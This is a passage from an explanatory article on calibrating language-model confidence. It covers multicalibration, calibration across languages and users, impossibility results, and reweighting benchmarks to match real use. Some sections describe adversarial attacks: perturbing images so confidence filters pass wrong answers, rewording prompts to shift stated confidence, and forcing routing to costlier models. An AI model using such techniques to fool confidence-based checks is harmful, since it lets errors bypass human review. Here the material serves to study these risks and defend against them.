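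They then trained a recalibrator, a smaller language model that reads 20 questions without the correct answers and predicts how accurate the main model will be above each of ten confidence thresholds. They trained it on 20,000 mixtures of subjects, such as 80% biology and 20% history, for which they could calculate the main model's accuracy. In practice, the 20 questions could come from the start of a user's session. The table shows the average ECE on 2,000 new mixtures.

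| Model and questions | No correction | One temperature for all mixtures | Temperature fitted on the 20 questions, with labels | Recalibrator, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM2-Large, XNLI | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.094 | 0.045 |
| PaLM2-Large, MMLU | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.079 | 0.053 |
| LLaMA-65B, MMLU | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.120 | 0.074 |

Fitting a temperature to the 20 graded answers gave worse calibration than no correction, because 20 answers are too few. The recalibrator did better without the grades because it had learned from many other questions how accuracy varies with subject. It still raised the ECE for some mixtures, including 38% of the MMLU mixtures for PaLM2-Large.

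The recalibrator also helped with subjects left out of its training. On mixtures of ten such XNLI domains, the goal was to find a confidence threshold above which at least 90% of answers were right. The recalibrator achieved this for 74% of the mixtures, compared with 63% for a single curve fitted on all the training data. All of these tests used multiple-choice questions.

### Correcting overlapping groups

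QA-calibration puts each question in one group, but the nurse who asks in Portuguese about a heart drug belongs to several. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration (calibration within every chosen group, up to a small tolerance) for such cases. They were concerned about fairness. A lender could assign everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. These predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole but would hurt members who were likely to repay.

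Their algorithm finds a group where confidence and accuracy disagree, corrects it, and looks again. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, give a version with these steps:

1. Round every confidence to a grid, such as multiples of 0.05.
2. For each group and each confidence level, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy on labelled questions. Square the gap and multiply it by the share of all answers that are in that group at that level.
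3. Take the group and level with the largest product, and change the confidence of those answers to their accuracy, rounded to the grid.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the products for each group add up to no more than a chosen limit.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, all with a confidence of 0.8, and 800 are right. As in the earlier example, 85% of the medical answers and 60% of the Portuguese ones are right. The developer names only these two groups.

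| Questions | Answers | Accuracy | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, in Portuguese | 100 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Medical, in other languages | 400 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Other, in Portuguese | 100 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Other, in other languages | 400 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

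At the start, the product is 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008 for Portuguese and 0.5 × 0.05² = 0.00125 for medical, so the algorithm first lowers all Portuguese answers to 0.6. The medical answers still at 0.8 are right 90% of the time, so it raises them to 0.9. It then raises the medical answers at 0.6 to 0.65 and lowers the Portuguese answers still at 0.6 to 0.55. The nurse's answers get the right confidence, although nobody defined a group for medical questions in Portuguese. But with a limit of 0.001, the algorithm would have stopped after the second round and left her answers at 0.6.

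Apart from rounding, each correction lowers the Brier score on the labelled questions by exactly the product in step 2, so the process has to end. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration hardly reduces accuracy, and they prove an upper limit on the number of labelled questions needed. The limit grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from ten groups to a thousand only triples it. But halving the tolerated error multiplies the limit by about 45, and halving the size of the smallest group nearly triples it.

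The algorithm may also overfit the labelled questions because it uses them repeatedly. Each correction changes which answers share a confidence, so the algorithm then tests new sets of answers on the same questions. The original version reduces this risk with a technique from privacy research that limits how much any single labelled case can affect the result.

### Do the groups help in practice?

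Detommaso and colleagues needed groups for text, which has no ready-made columns for age or sex. They either clustered questions by meaning or asked a language model yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether a question involves mathematics. They then tested the corrections on four models. Averaging their published results over 16 MMLU topics gives these squared calibration errors:

| Correction | Average squared error |
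|---|---|
| None | 0.091 |
| Basic multicalibration, as in the steps above | 0.041 |
| One two-number correction for all questions | 0.027 |
| Improved multicalibration | 0.023 |

The basic algorithm did worse than a correction that ignored groups, because it estimated accuracy from small sets of answers. The improved version corrects larger sets, such as all of a group's answers with a confidence of at most 0.6, and stops when the error on separate questions no longer falls. Even then, ordinary recalibration accounted for most of the gain.

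Grouping answers helps more when the groups provide information about correctness that the confidence misses. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) grouped answers by features of the reasoning the model wrote before answering, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. The paper started with a predictor that was already multicalibrated by topic. On computer security questions where the predictor's confidence was between 70% and 80%, it looked well calibrated, with a mean confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% for the rest. The 50.0% figure comes from only about 34 answers, so it is uncertain by about 17 points either way, which is too little to explain the difference.

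They compared different collections of groups for the model Qwen3-8B on four benchmarks. The table shows Brier scores on separate test questions, where lower is better.

| Groups used in the correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One group with all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
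| Features of the reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the Brier score by between 4.5% and 15.0%. A correction that used only the reasoning groups also improved calibration within topics. This is useful for individual users because a developer may not know who is asking or why. If a user's questions are harder than they look and the model's reasoning shows hesitation, the correction can lower the confidence without any information about the user. The developer still needs labelled answers from the kind of use the correction is for.

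### The same questions in different languages

Users can be grouped by language, and translated benchmarks allow a cleaner comparison than most because the questions stay the same. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight model families on MMLU questions that people had translated into 14 languages. LLaMA3 had an ECE of 0.05 in English and an average of 0.23 in the other languages. Seven of the eight models were better calibrated in English. The gap was smallest for Qwen3, whose training data covered 119 languages. The exception, Olmo3, had an ECE of almost 0.3 in English and in the other languages.

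Zhou and colleagues describe LLaMA3 as underconfident outside English, even though it was less accurate there (41% against 61%) and the hard-easy effect would predict overconfidence. Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. Lowering the confidence of every answer outside English would therefore help Aya's users but worsen calibration for LLaMA3's.

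A single correction for "other languages" would not work well either. LLaMA3's ECE was 0.11 in Portuguese and 0.31 in Korean. It was only 0.08 in Yoruba, where the model did little better than guessing but its confidence was also low. In Chinese, the ECE was 0.42 and accuracy was 23%, below the 25% expected from guessing, which looks more like a formatting problem than a lack of knowledge. Leaving Chinese out barely changes the average. Zhou and colleagues improved calibration by reading confidence from layers shortly before the last one, chosen separately for each language.

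Differences in confidence also affect which users get help from a stronger model. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) simulated systems in which a small model answers first and passes the half of the questions it is least confident about to a larger one. The simulations covered English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, in nine combinations of three model families and three benchmarks. With one confidence ranking for all languages, the share of questions passed on differed between languages by 3 to 30 percentage points. English had the lowest share in five of the nine combinations.

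Unequal shares don't prove miscalibration, because a small model that is better at English should keep more English questions if its confidence is calibrated. But in this study, on a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, the small models were wrong on 63% to 86% of the fifth of questions they were most confident about. When the researchers passed on the same share of questions in every language, overall accuracy stayed statistically the same in seven of the nine combinations, and average accuracy in English rose by 1.35 points.

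### How many answers does it take to measure one user?

A developer could skip the groups and measure calibration for each user directly. If the true accuracy at some confidence is near 80%, the number of graded answers needed to measure it is

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / margin²

where 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% margin of error. A margin of 5 percentage points takes 246 answers, and that covers only one confidence level. Measuring five levels this precisely could take over 1,000. A margin of 10 points takes 62 answers per level. With 20 answers, the margin is about 18 points, so the developer could hardly tell a calibrated model from one that is overconfident by 15 points. Someone also has to grade the answers, and users who already know the right answer seldom need to ask.

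A compromise is to combine a user's record with everyone else's. Suppose that when the model gives answers with 80% confidence, its accuracy averages 80% over all users, with a standard deviation of 10 points between users. The best simple estimate for one user then treats the overall average as 15 extra answers, 12 of them right. If the model has given her 15 graded answers and 9 are right, its estimated accuracy for her is 21 out of 30, or 70%, rather than the observed 60%. If accuracy varies less between users, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average counts as 63 answers and the estimate is 76%. A user's own record starts to matter after a few dozen answers, but only if accuracy really differs between users.

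### Can every single answer be calibrated?

A stricter requirement than calibration for each user is that the confidence be right for each question. Statisticians have proved that no method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, such as 10 to 15 points. These ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. Earlier work had shown that a method guaranteed to be right 95% of the time for every individual patient would have to give infinitely wide ranges on average.

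Barber and colleagues then weakened the requirement so that it applied only to groups that include at least 10% of patients. A crude solution is to give everyone a range that is right 99.5% of the time, because even if all the errors fell within one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. The researchers proved that no method can do essentially better if it has to cover every possible group of that size. Guarantees become feasible for a limited collection of groups, such as patients who resemble each other, and multicalibration relies on a similar restriction. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists later methods that weaken the guarantee in other ways or add assumptions about the data.

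Those results concern ranges for a quantity. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves a similar result for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an answer is right. Suppose a model gets 80% of a large set of questions right, and no question appears twice. It may have had an 80% chance on every question, or it may have been certain to get four fifths of them right and the rest wrong. The results would look the same, so an interval for the chance on a new question has to allow for 0 and 1 as well as 0.8. If the chance is 80% on every question, then by Barber's formula a 95% interval must be at least 0.875 wide on average, however many answers the developer has graded.

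It's unclear what the right confidence is for a single answer from a language model. Detommaso and colleagues note that once the question and the answer are fixed, the probability that the answer is right may be either 1 or 0. A model calibrated in this sense would have to give 100% confidence to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one. A confidence of 80% only makes sense for an answer considered as one of a group, and choosing the group is the reference class problem again.

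One way around the impossibility results is to make random forecasts. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, study predictions of quantities. Suppose a customer's true credit score is 600. A forecaster who always gives 620 as the median, the value the score is equally likely to fall above or below, is too high for this customer every time. If the forecaster instead tosses a coin to choose between 580 and 620, the customer's score falls below the stated median half the time and above it half the time, as it should.

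With these randomised forecasts, no group gets predictions that are consistently too high or too low, even if nobody knows the group exists. Zhao and colleagues predicted crime rates in neighbourhoods and found that their method reduced the calibration error in the worst-affected groups without being told what the groups were. They also simulated a bank whose customers apply for loans when they expect it to overrate them. The bank did better with randomised forecasts than with ordinary ones, but when customers applied at random, it did worse with the randomised forecasts.

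Randomizing makes the forecasts less precise because it adds error to each one. Averaging several forecasts for the same person removes the randomness that the guarantee depends on. The method also doesn't apply to answers that are either right or wrong. A user who sees a single randomized forecast knows only that it was as likely to be too high as too low, and learns nothing more about her own case.

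### When users change their questions

A correction based on a user's past questions assumes that she will keep asking similar ones, but people learn from the answers they get. Suppose the answers the model gives a user with 80% confidence are an equal mix of the earlier types A (well-documented facts) and B (obscure ones), so the model is calibrated for her at that confidence. If she notices the errors and starts looking up obscure facts elsewhere, the model becomes underconfident on the questions she still asks. If the good answers lead her to ask harder questions, the model may become overconfident instead.

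The model's confidence can also change what she asks. Suppose she rewords each question until the model's confidence is at least 90%. Some of the answers she keeps will have high confidence partly by chance, so they will tend to be right less often than their confidence levels. Recalibrating on those answers would change which ones she keeps, as in the earlier example of the two ads.

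## What if someone picks questions to exploit the model's confidence?

Even when a model is calibrated on average, there can be a gap between its confidence and what someone else knows about its errors. Users who drift towards harder questions exploit this gap by accident. An opponent can exploit it deliberately by choosing ordinary questions on which the model's confidence is wrong. This changes only the question distribution, and the model works exactly as it did in testing. The opponent can also alter an input, such as an image, so that the model reports a different confidence.

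### A bet against the model

Dawid explains that your probability for an event can be defined as the price at which you would accept either side of a bet on it. Suppose a company backs its model's confidence this way. Whenever the model answers with 80% confidence, the company will buy or sell, for 0.80, a ticket that pays 1 if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong.

In the earlier example, the model gives a confidence of 0.8 to both type A and type B answers, but is right on 95% of type A and 65% of type B. An opponent who can't tell the types apart breaks even on an equal mix. One who can tell them apart gains on both:

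| Question type | Accuracy | Opponent's side | Average gain per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | Buys at 0.80 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.65 | Sells at 0.80 | 0.15 |

If she sells 100 tickets on type B questions, she gains 15 on average and loses money less than one time in a thousand. She doesn't need to know any of the answers, or even be good at recognising the types. If she classifies only 60% of the questions correctly, she still gains 0.03 per ticket.

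Changing the shared price doesn't help the company. If it notices its losses on type B and lowers the price to 0.65, she can buy type A tickets and gain 0.30 on each. At any price between 0.65 and 0.95, she earns 0.30 in total by trading one ticket of each type. The company can avoid these losses only by pricing the types separately, as a multicalibrated model would for the groups its developers had listed.

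Difficulty is an obvious feature for an opponent to use. If each ticket had been priced at the models' mean confidence in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, the opponent would have gained 0.25 per ticket by selling on the law school puzzles and 0.12 per ticket by buying on SAT English.

### The same problem in insurance and trading

Economists call this adverse selection. Suppose an insurer pays 100 whenever an answer with 80% confidence turns out to be wrong. If half the questions are type A and half are type B, it pays out 20 per question on average, so it charges 20. But people with type A questions expect to lose only 5, so they don't buy. The only buyers are people with type B questions, who expect to lose 35, so the insurer pays out 35 for every 20 it collects. Real insurers reduce the problem by asking about age, health or smoking and charging different groups different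 prices.

A dealer in a financial market usually can't ask what a trader knows, so it buys at a slightly lower price than it sells at. The difference, paid by ordinary traders, covers the dealer's losses to well-informed ones. If one trader in five can tell type A from type B and the others trade at random, the dealer breaks even by buying at 0.77 and selling at 0.83. Software that acts on a model's confidence can leave a similar margin by requiring more confidence than it otherwise would, but it will then reject more of the good answers that honest users get.

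### Sequences chosen by an opponent

A forecaster who learns from his losses should be harder to exploit. Statisticians study this as a repeated game in which a forecaster states a probability of rain each day and then finds out whether it rained.

Under Dawid's 1982 theorem, described earlier, the forecaster must expect to be calibrated even if someone picks the test days one at a time, using all earlier outcomes. The forecaster may still turn out to be miscalibrated, and the theorem doesn't cover an opponent who knows more than the forecaster, such as one who can tell type A from type B when the forecaster can't.

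Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, turned this expectation into a criterion that forecasts should meet. He proved that any two sequences of forecasts that meet it agree in the long run, though the values they agree on depend on the information the forecasters use.

An example in *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) shows why it matters which subsets of days one checks for calibration. Two dry days alternate with two wet days, and the forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain. He is calibrated over all days, over the odd days and over the even days. But it always rains after two dry days in a row, so an opponent who bets only then can buy a ticket on rain for 0.50 and win every time.

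Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no forecaster with a fixed method can be calibrated against every opponent. The opponent can work out the next forecast and always set the chance of rain to something else. Dawid gave a simpler example in the same year, in which it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. Every forecast is then at least 50 points away from the frequency of rain that follows it. As the philosopher Gordon Belot notes, the forecaster can't guarantee calibration even when the days are sorted into just two groups, those with forecasts of 50% or more and the rest.

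An opponent who can use the same language model privately can try out questions and submit only those it gets wrong, much as benchmark makers keep questions that models fail. Choosing questions this way doesn't turn the model's right answers into wrong ones. If the model is calibrated, she has to check about 20 answers given with 95% confidence to find a wrong one, or about 100 given with 99% confidence.

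### Why randomising helps

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence if he chooses his forecasts partly at random. An opponent who picks the outcomes may know his method and all his past forecasts, but she must pick each outcome before she sees the random draw.

Their later review uses game theory to prove a version of this. Suppose the opponent had to go first and announce the probability that she will pick each sequence of weather. The forecaster could then calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest multiple of 1/k, which would keep his expected squared calibration error to about 1/k or less. By the minimax theorem, a player who may randomise is at no disadvantage going first in a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss. So some random method must do equally well when the forecaster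 goes first.

This argument shows that a method exists but doesn't provide one. In one simple method, the forecaster uses only multiples of 0.1 and records, for each of them, how many more rainy days have followed it than he predicted. If one of the records is exactly zero, he uses that forecast. Otherwise, because the record for a forecast of 0 can't be negative and the record for 1 can't be positive, there must be two neighbouring forecasts where it has rained too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one.

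Suppose it has rained on six more days than expected after forecasts of 0.4 and on three fewer after forecasts of 0.5. The forecaster then says 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3. Rain would worsen the record at 0.4 and improve the one at 0.5, while a dry day would do the opposite. Because 1/3 × 6 equals 2/3 × 3, the two effects almost cancel on average, whatever weather the opponent picks. The opponent could do damage only if she knew which forecast he was about to make. With a finer grid of possible forecasts, he can make the remaining error as small as he likes.

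Smorodinsky, Vohra and Sandroni (2003), in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, extended the result to many selections at once. A checking rule picks days, such as all odd days or all days after rain, based on what has happened so far. For any list of such rules, even an infinite one, they constructed a forecasting method that is calibrated on the days each rule picks, no matter what the weather turns out to be. The list can include every rule that a computer program could carry out. Lehrer had proved a similar result in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*.

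### What these guarantees leave out

A forecaster can meet these guarantees without knowing anything about the weather. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day, and a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, like the model with constant confidence described earlier. A checking rule that picks the days after rain would expose him, but adding more rules can't solve the problem completely. Foster and Vohra's review describes a theorem by Sandroni about tests that end after a fixed number of forecasts. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would probably pass such a test, someone who knows nothing can pass it just as reliably by randomising their forecasts.

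The methods also need feedback after each forecast. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that a forecaster who learns every outcome before his next forecast should always expect to be calibrated. Without feedback, he should expect this on a set of similar events only if he regards them as independent. A company rarely finds out whether each of its model's answers was right, and an opponent has no reason to report the mistakes she profits from.

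Even with feedback, calibration takes time. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that the error generally shrinks no faster than 1/√T over T forecasts, so halving it takes at least four times as many forecasts. An opponent can therefore profit from the model's early errors and stop before its calibration improves.

Finally, the opponent must commit to a question before seeing the random draw. The guarantee fails if she knows that the model's answer is wrong and can resubmit the question until the reported confidence happens to be high.

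### Altering inputs to change the confidence

The other threat is that someone alters the inputs to make the model's confidence wrong, rather than finding questions where it already is. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, made tiny changes to photographs that lowered an image classifier's confidence in right labels and raised it in wrong ones. The labels themselves stayed the same, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would have missed the attack. But the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average error rate over all levels of coverage, became 3.5 to 6.5 times as large, even though the attack was designed without access to the classifier. Averaging the confidence of several classifiers gave some protection, while standard training against altered images gave little.

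More recent work finds the same weakness in models that answer questions about images. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, tested four models on three benchmarks, using seven ways to compute confidence from inside the model. Before the attack, the median AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and benchmark. The attack lowered it to at most 0.09 without changing any answers, so wrong answers nearly always had higher confidence than right ones. This attack used knowledge of which answers were right, but without that knowledge the researchers could still bring AUROC below 0.5 for the two confidence measures they tested.

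They also simulated a filter that accepts only confident answers, set to let through 10% of wrong answers under normal conditions. In the worst case, the attack got the filter to accept 85% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. When they aimed the attack at the filter itself, the accepted answers were less accurate than the full set of answers for every model and benchmark, so the operator would have done better without a filter.

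No defence they tried was both useful and robust. In one case, they trained a confidence measure to resist the attack, which raised its AUROC under attack from 0.06 to 0.39 but lowered its normal AUROC from 0.87 to 0.63. They also had a separate model judge whether the answers were right. How well this worked depended on the attacker's access to that second model:

| Attacker's access to the second model | Average AUROC |
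|---|---|
| No attack | 0.66 |
| None | 0.57 |
| Sees only its decisions | 0.60 |
| Sees its scores | 0.48 |
| Full access to its internals | 0.29 |

The measured effects are smaller for confidence that a model states in words. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) reworded questions while trying to keep their meaning. They report that average confidence fell by up to 30%, but two of their methods lowered it by only about 6 and 8 points on average. The models, mainly Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, also changed many of their answers. Most of the defences the researchers tried didn't help or made things worse.

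Stated confidence can change even when nobody is attacking the model. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) asked two models for their confidence in fixed answers, using differently worded prompts with the same meaning. Changing the prompt moved 4% to 9% of the answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found stated confidence fairly stable under reworded prompts, though less so for smaller models. These findings are compatible because a small change in confidence can move an answer across the threshold if it was already close.

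Checking whether several sampled answers agree is not a reliable safeguard either. In the study with the 0.8 threshold, one model made nine errors, and on four of them all three extra samples supported the wrong answer. An opponent who picks questions about common misconceptions could expect many such errors.

### Which systems are at risk?

Some services pass a question to a stronger model when a cheap one is uncertain. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes confidence computed from token probabilities as the established signal for this. Users have a reason to lower that confidence, because they get the stronger model while the provider pays for it, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *Forced Deferral* that altered images can lower it. Users can also get the stronger model by asking harder questions, which takes no technical skill. Either way, the provider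 mainly loses money, and it can limit the loss by capping how often each user gets the stronger model.

Other systems pass uncertain answers to a person to check. Lowering the confidence, as Obadinma and Zhu did, wastes that person's time but doesn't let more errors through. Raising it on wrong answers is more dangerous, because those answers then skip the check. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did this, but they needed access to the model's internals and control over the image. An attacker might have both if a company uses a model with public weights to read documents that customers upload. The attack is much less realistic against a model whose internals are secret. Recompressing the images on arrival shrank the range over which the researchers could move the confidence by between a quarter and two thirds.

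The greatest risk is probably in systems that approve requests automatically, where an opponent may only have to choose what to submit. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that approves the applicants its model is most confident will repay. Suppose, similarly, that a shop automatically pays refund claims when its model is at least 80% sure they are valid. In a typical month it pays 1,000 claims, of which 800 are valid. A group of fraudsters learns which kinds of claim get through and files 50 invalid claims of those kinds. The shop pays all 50, and the share of paid claims that are valid falls only from 80% to 76%.

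Calibrating the model separately for each kind of claim would help only if fraudulent claims differed from honest ones in the information given to the model. The fraudsters know that their claims are invalid, so they select by the outcome itself. Checking a random 100 of the paid claims would probably not reveal the change either, because the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. If the fraud comes from new accounts, checking their claims separately would work better. The shop can also make the fraud harder to prepare by hiding the model's confidence from customers and limiting how often they can resubmit a claim.

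## Can benchmark results be reweighted to represent real use?

Evaluators can reweight benchmark results to represent real use if the benchmark contains every kind of question that people really ask and if, at a given confidence, the model is as accurate on each kind in the benchmark as it is in real use. A company can usually find out what its ordinary users ask, whereas an opponent who picks questions to exploit a model hides which ones they pick. To reweight the results for its users, the company needs correct answers only for the benchmark questions, not for the users' questions.

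### Importance weighting step by step

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers on a benchmark with 80% confidence. Half are to hard questions, of which it gets 60% right, and half are to easy questions, of which it gets 95% right. Its accuracy is 77.5%, so it looks slightly overconfident. But of the answers it gives real users with 80% confidence, only 10% are to hard questions. To correct for this, an evaluator takes these steps:

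1. Sort the benchmark questions and the real questions into the same kinds.
2. Divide each kind's share of real use by its share of the benchmark. The result is the kind's weight.
3. Multiply the benchmark counts by the weights and recalculate accuracy.

| Kind | Answers | Right | Weight | Weighted answers | Weighted right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 500 | 300 | 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 | 100 | 60 |
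| Easy | 500 | 475 | 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 | 900 | 855 |
| Total | 1,000 | 775 | | 1,000 | 915 |

The estimated accuracy in real use is 91.5%, so the model is underconfident there by 11.5 points. To estimate ECE, the evaluator repeats this calculation for every confidence bin and weights each bin's gap by its share of real answers. The evaluator can learn how often the model reports each confidence, and for which kinds of question, by running it on real questions without grading the answers.

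Pollsters use a version of this method called post-stratification. If too many older people answer a poll, pollsters calculate the result for each age group and average the results, weighting each by the group's share of the population. In this example, that gives 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.915, as before. Importance weighting is more general because it can give every question its own weight. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) applies it to predict a model's score on a new benchmark from its results on an old one.

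Weighting usually makes an estimate less precise, because a few questions can end up with most of the influence. The effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size of the 1,000 weighted answers is 1,000² / (500 × 0.2² + 500 × 1.8²), or about 610. By this measure, they carry as much information as 610 answers drawn from real use. The formula is a rule of thumb that ignores how much the results vary within each kind of question. Most of the weight here falls on easy questions, which the model nearly always gets right, so the 1,000 answers are actually equivalent to about 950 from real use. If real use were 90% hard questions, they would be equivalent to about 600.

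The loss is much greater when the benchmark has few questions of a kind that is common in real use. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers belong to a kind that makes up half of real use, each of those 10 gets a weight of 50 and the effective sample size falls to 40. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends reporting the effective sample size and the largest single weight's share of the total, so readers can see when a few answers determine the result.

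### When the assumptions fail

Reweighting can't make up for a kind of question that the benchmark lacks. If 5% of real questions are in Portuguese and the benchmark has none, the evaluator can estimate accuracy on the other 95%, but accuracy on the Portuguese questions could be anything from 0 to 100%. The estimate of overall accuracy is therefore a range 5 percentage points wide.

It's harder to tell whether a model's accuracy on each kind of question is the same in the benchmark and in real use. The evaluator has to sort real questions before anyone grades the answers, so "hard" can't be a kind if the only sign of difficulty is that models fail. Topic, language and length are easier to recognise. But if a benchmark takes its medical questions from a licensing exam and patients ask simpler ones, weighting by topic will make the model look less accurate on patients' questions than it is.

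In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) define a "deployment-weighted" benchmark score. They assume that the chance of a right answer given a question's features stays the same even if the mix of features changes. They work out the theory of the score, but their experiments test only their main method, which estimates accuracy separately for each kind of question.

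Adversarial collection breaks the assumption, because it removes questions the model got right from every kind. Suppose the benchmark's makers keep all the questions the model got wrong and a quarter of those it got right. At 80% confidence, accuracy on the kept questions falls from 60% to 27% for hard questions and from 95% to 83% for easy ones. Weighting these to match real use, where 10% of questions are hard, gives 77%, so the model looks overconfident by 3 points. Its accuracy in real use is actually 91.5%, which makes it underconfident by 11.5 points.

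An evaluator could undo such a filter by weighting answers by correctness, counting each right answer four times. This is a correction for label shift, in which the frequency of each outcome changes but cases with the same outcome look the same as before. The evaluator would have to know the factor of four, and it would have to be the same for every kind of question. The filter for Humanity's Last Exam left almost no questions that the models on its panel answer correctly, so those models have too few right answers to reweight.

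Label shift corrections are more useful for tasks such as spam filtering. Suppose a filter flags 90% of spam and 10% of other mail, and was calibrated where 20% of mail was spam. At a new company, it flags 50% of all mail. If s is the share of spam there, then 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.5, so half of the mail is spam. The odds of spam have risen from 0.25 to 1, so the company should multiply the filter's odds that each message is spam by four. This correction doesn't require labels for the new mail, but it fails if the new company also receives a different style of spam.

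Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, use weights based on correctness for another purpose, to compare models with different accuracies. If one model gets 80% right and another 60%, weighting the first model's right answers by 0.75 and its wrong answers by 2 lowers its weighted accuracy to 60%. This adjustment and two related ones often reversed which model looked better calibrated.

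The reversals are hard to interpret because these weights can make a calibrated model look overconfident. For example, if each of the two models always states its own average accuracy as its confidence, both are perfectly calibrated. After weighting, the first model still states 80% but has an accuracy of 60%. The weighted figure compares how the models assign confidence to right and wrong answers, but doesn't estimate the first model's calibration on any questions users ask.

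### Getting the weights from the text itself

Evaluators often have no list of question types, but they can instead train a classifier to tell benchmark questions from questions in real use. They turn each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Suppose the two sets are equally large, and the classifier gives a benchmark question a 75% chance of coming from real use. The question's weight is then 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. This weight estimates the density ratio, which is how many times as common such questions are in real use as in the benchmark.

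Reweighting becomes unreliable if the classifier can almost always tell benchmark questions from user prompts. Nearly every benchmark question then gets a weight close to zero, and the result depends on a few unusual ones. The classifier may separate them this well because benchmark questions tend to be tidy and complete, while users type fragments and paste in documents.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, faced this problem when they weighted exam questions. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a confidence. It uses labelled questions to choose a probability threshold, then includes every option that meets it, so that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. This guarantee holds only if the new questions resemble the labelled ones.

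The researchers tested 16 models on 272 pairs of exam subjects, choosing the threshold on one subject and testing it on the other. For several models, the standard method fell short of 90% on more than half the pairs. Weighting the labelled questions by their estimated density ratios raised the median for every model and made the sets somewhat larger.

Lin and colleagues' method also includes a safeguard that makes the sets larger when the effective sample size is small. By their formula, the safeguard takes up at most 4% of the total weight when the effective sample size is 610, and at most 14% when it is 40. Above 10%, the set includes every option, so it always contains the correct answer but gives the user no information. The method needs a batch of unlabelled questions from the new subject, and it was tested only on multiple-choice questions.

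A density ratio can't fix a confidence signal that carries no information. It was one of five corrections that She and colleagues tried on medical questions, and it failed on the specialist set because all of those questions looked similarly unfamiliar. On MMLU-Pro, it lowered AUROC from 0.89 to 0.16.

### Recalibrating for questions without answers

Developers can use the same weights to correct a model's confidence for real use. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, prove that the weighted loss on the old data equals, on average, the ordinary loss on the new data, provided that only the mix of inputs has changed. A developer can therefore fit a temperature that suits real use to weighted, labelled benchmark questions.

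The proof does not establish how precise the result is. Pampari and Ermon point out that the variance can grow as the two sets become less alike and that the weights become infinite or undefined where the old data has no examples.

Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tried this on image classifiers. They used handwritten digits (MNIST and USPS), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and pictures of office objects (DSLR and Amazon). The last column adds a step that trains the network to represent the images so that the two sets are hard to tell apart. The figures are ECEs on the new set:

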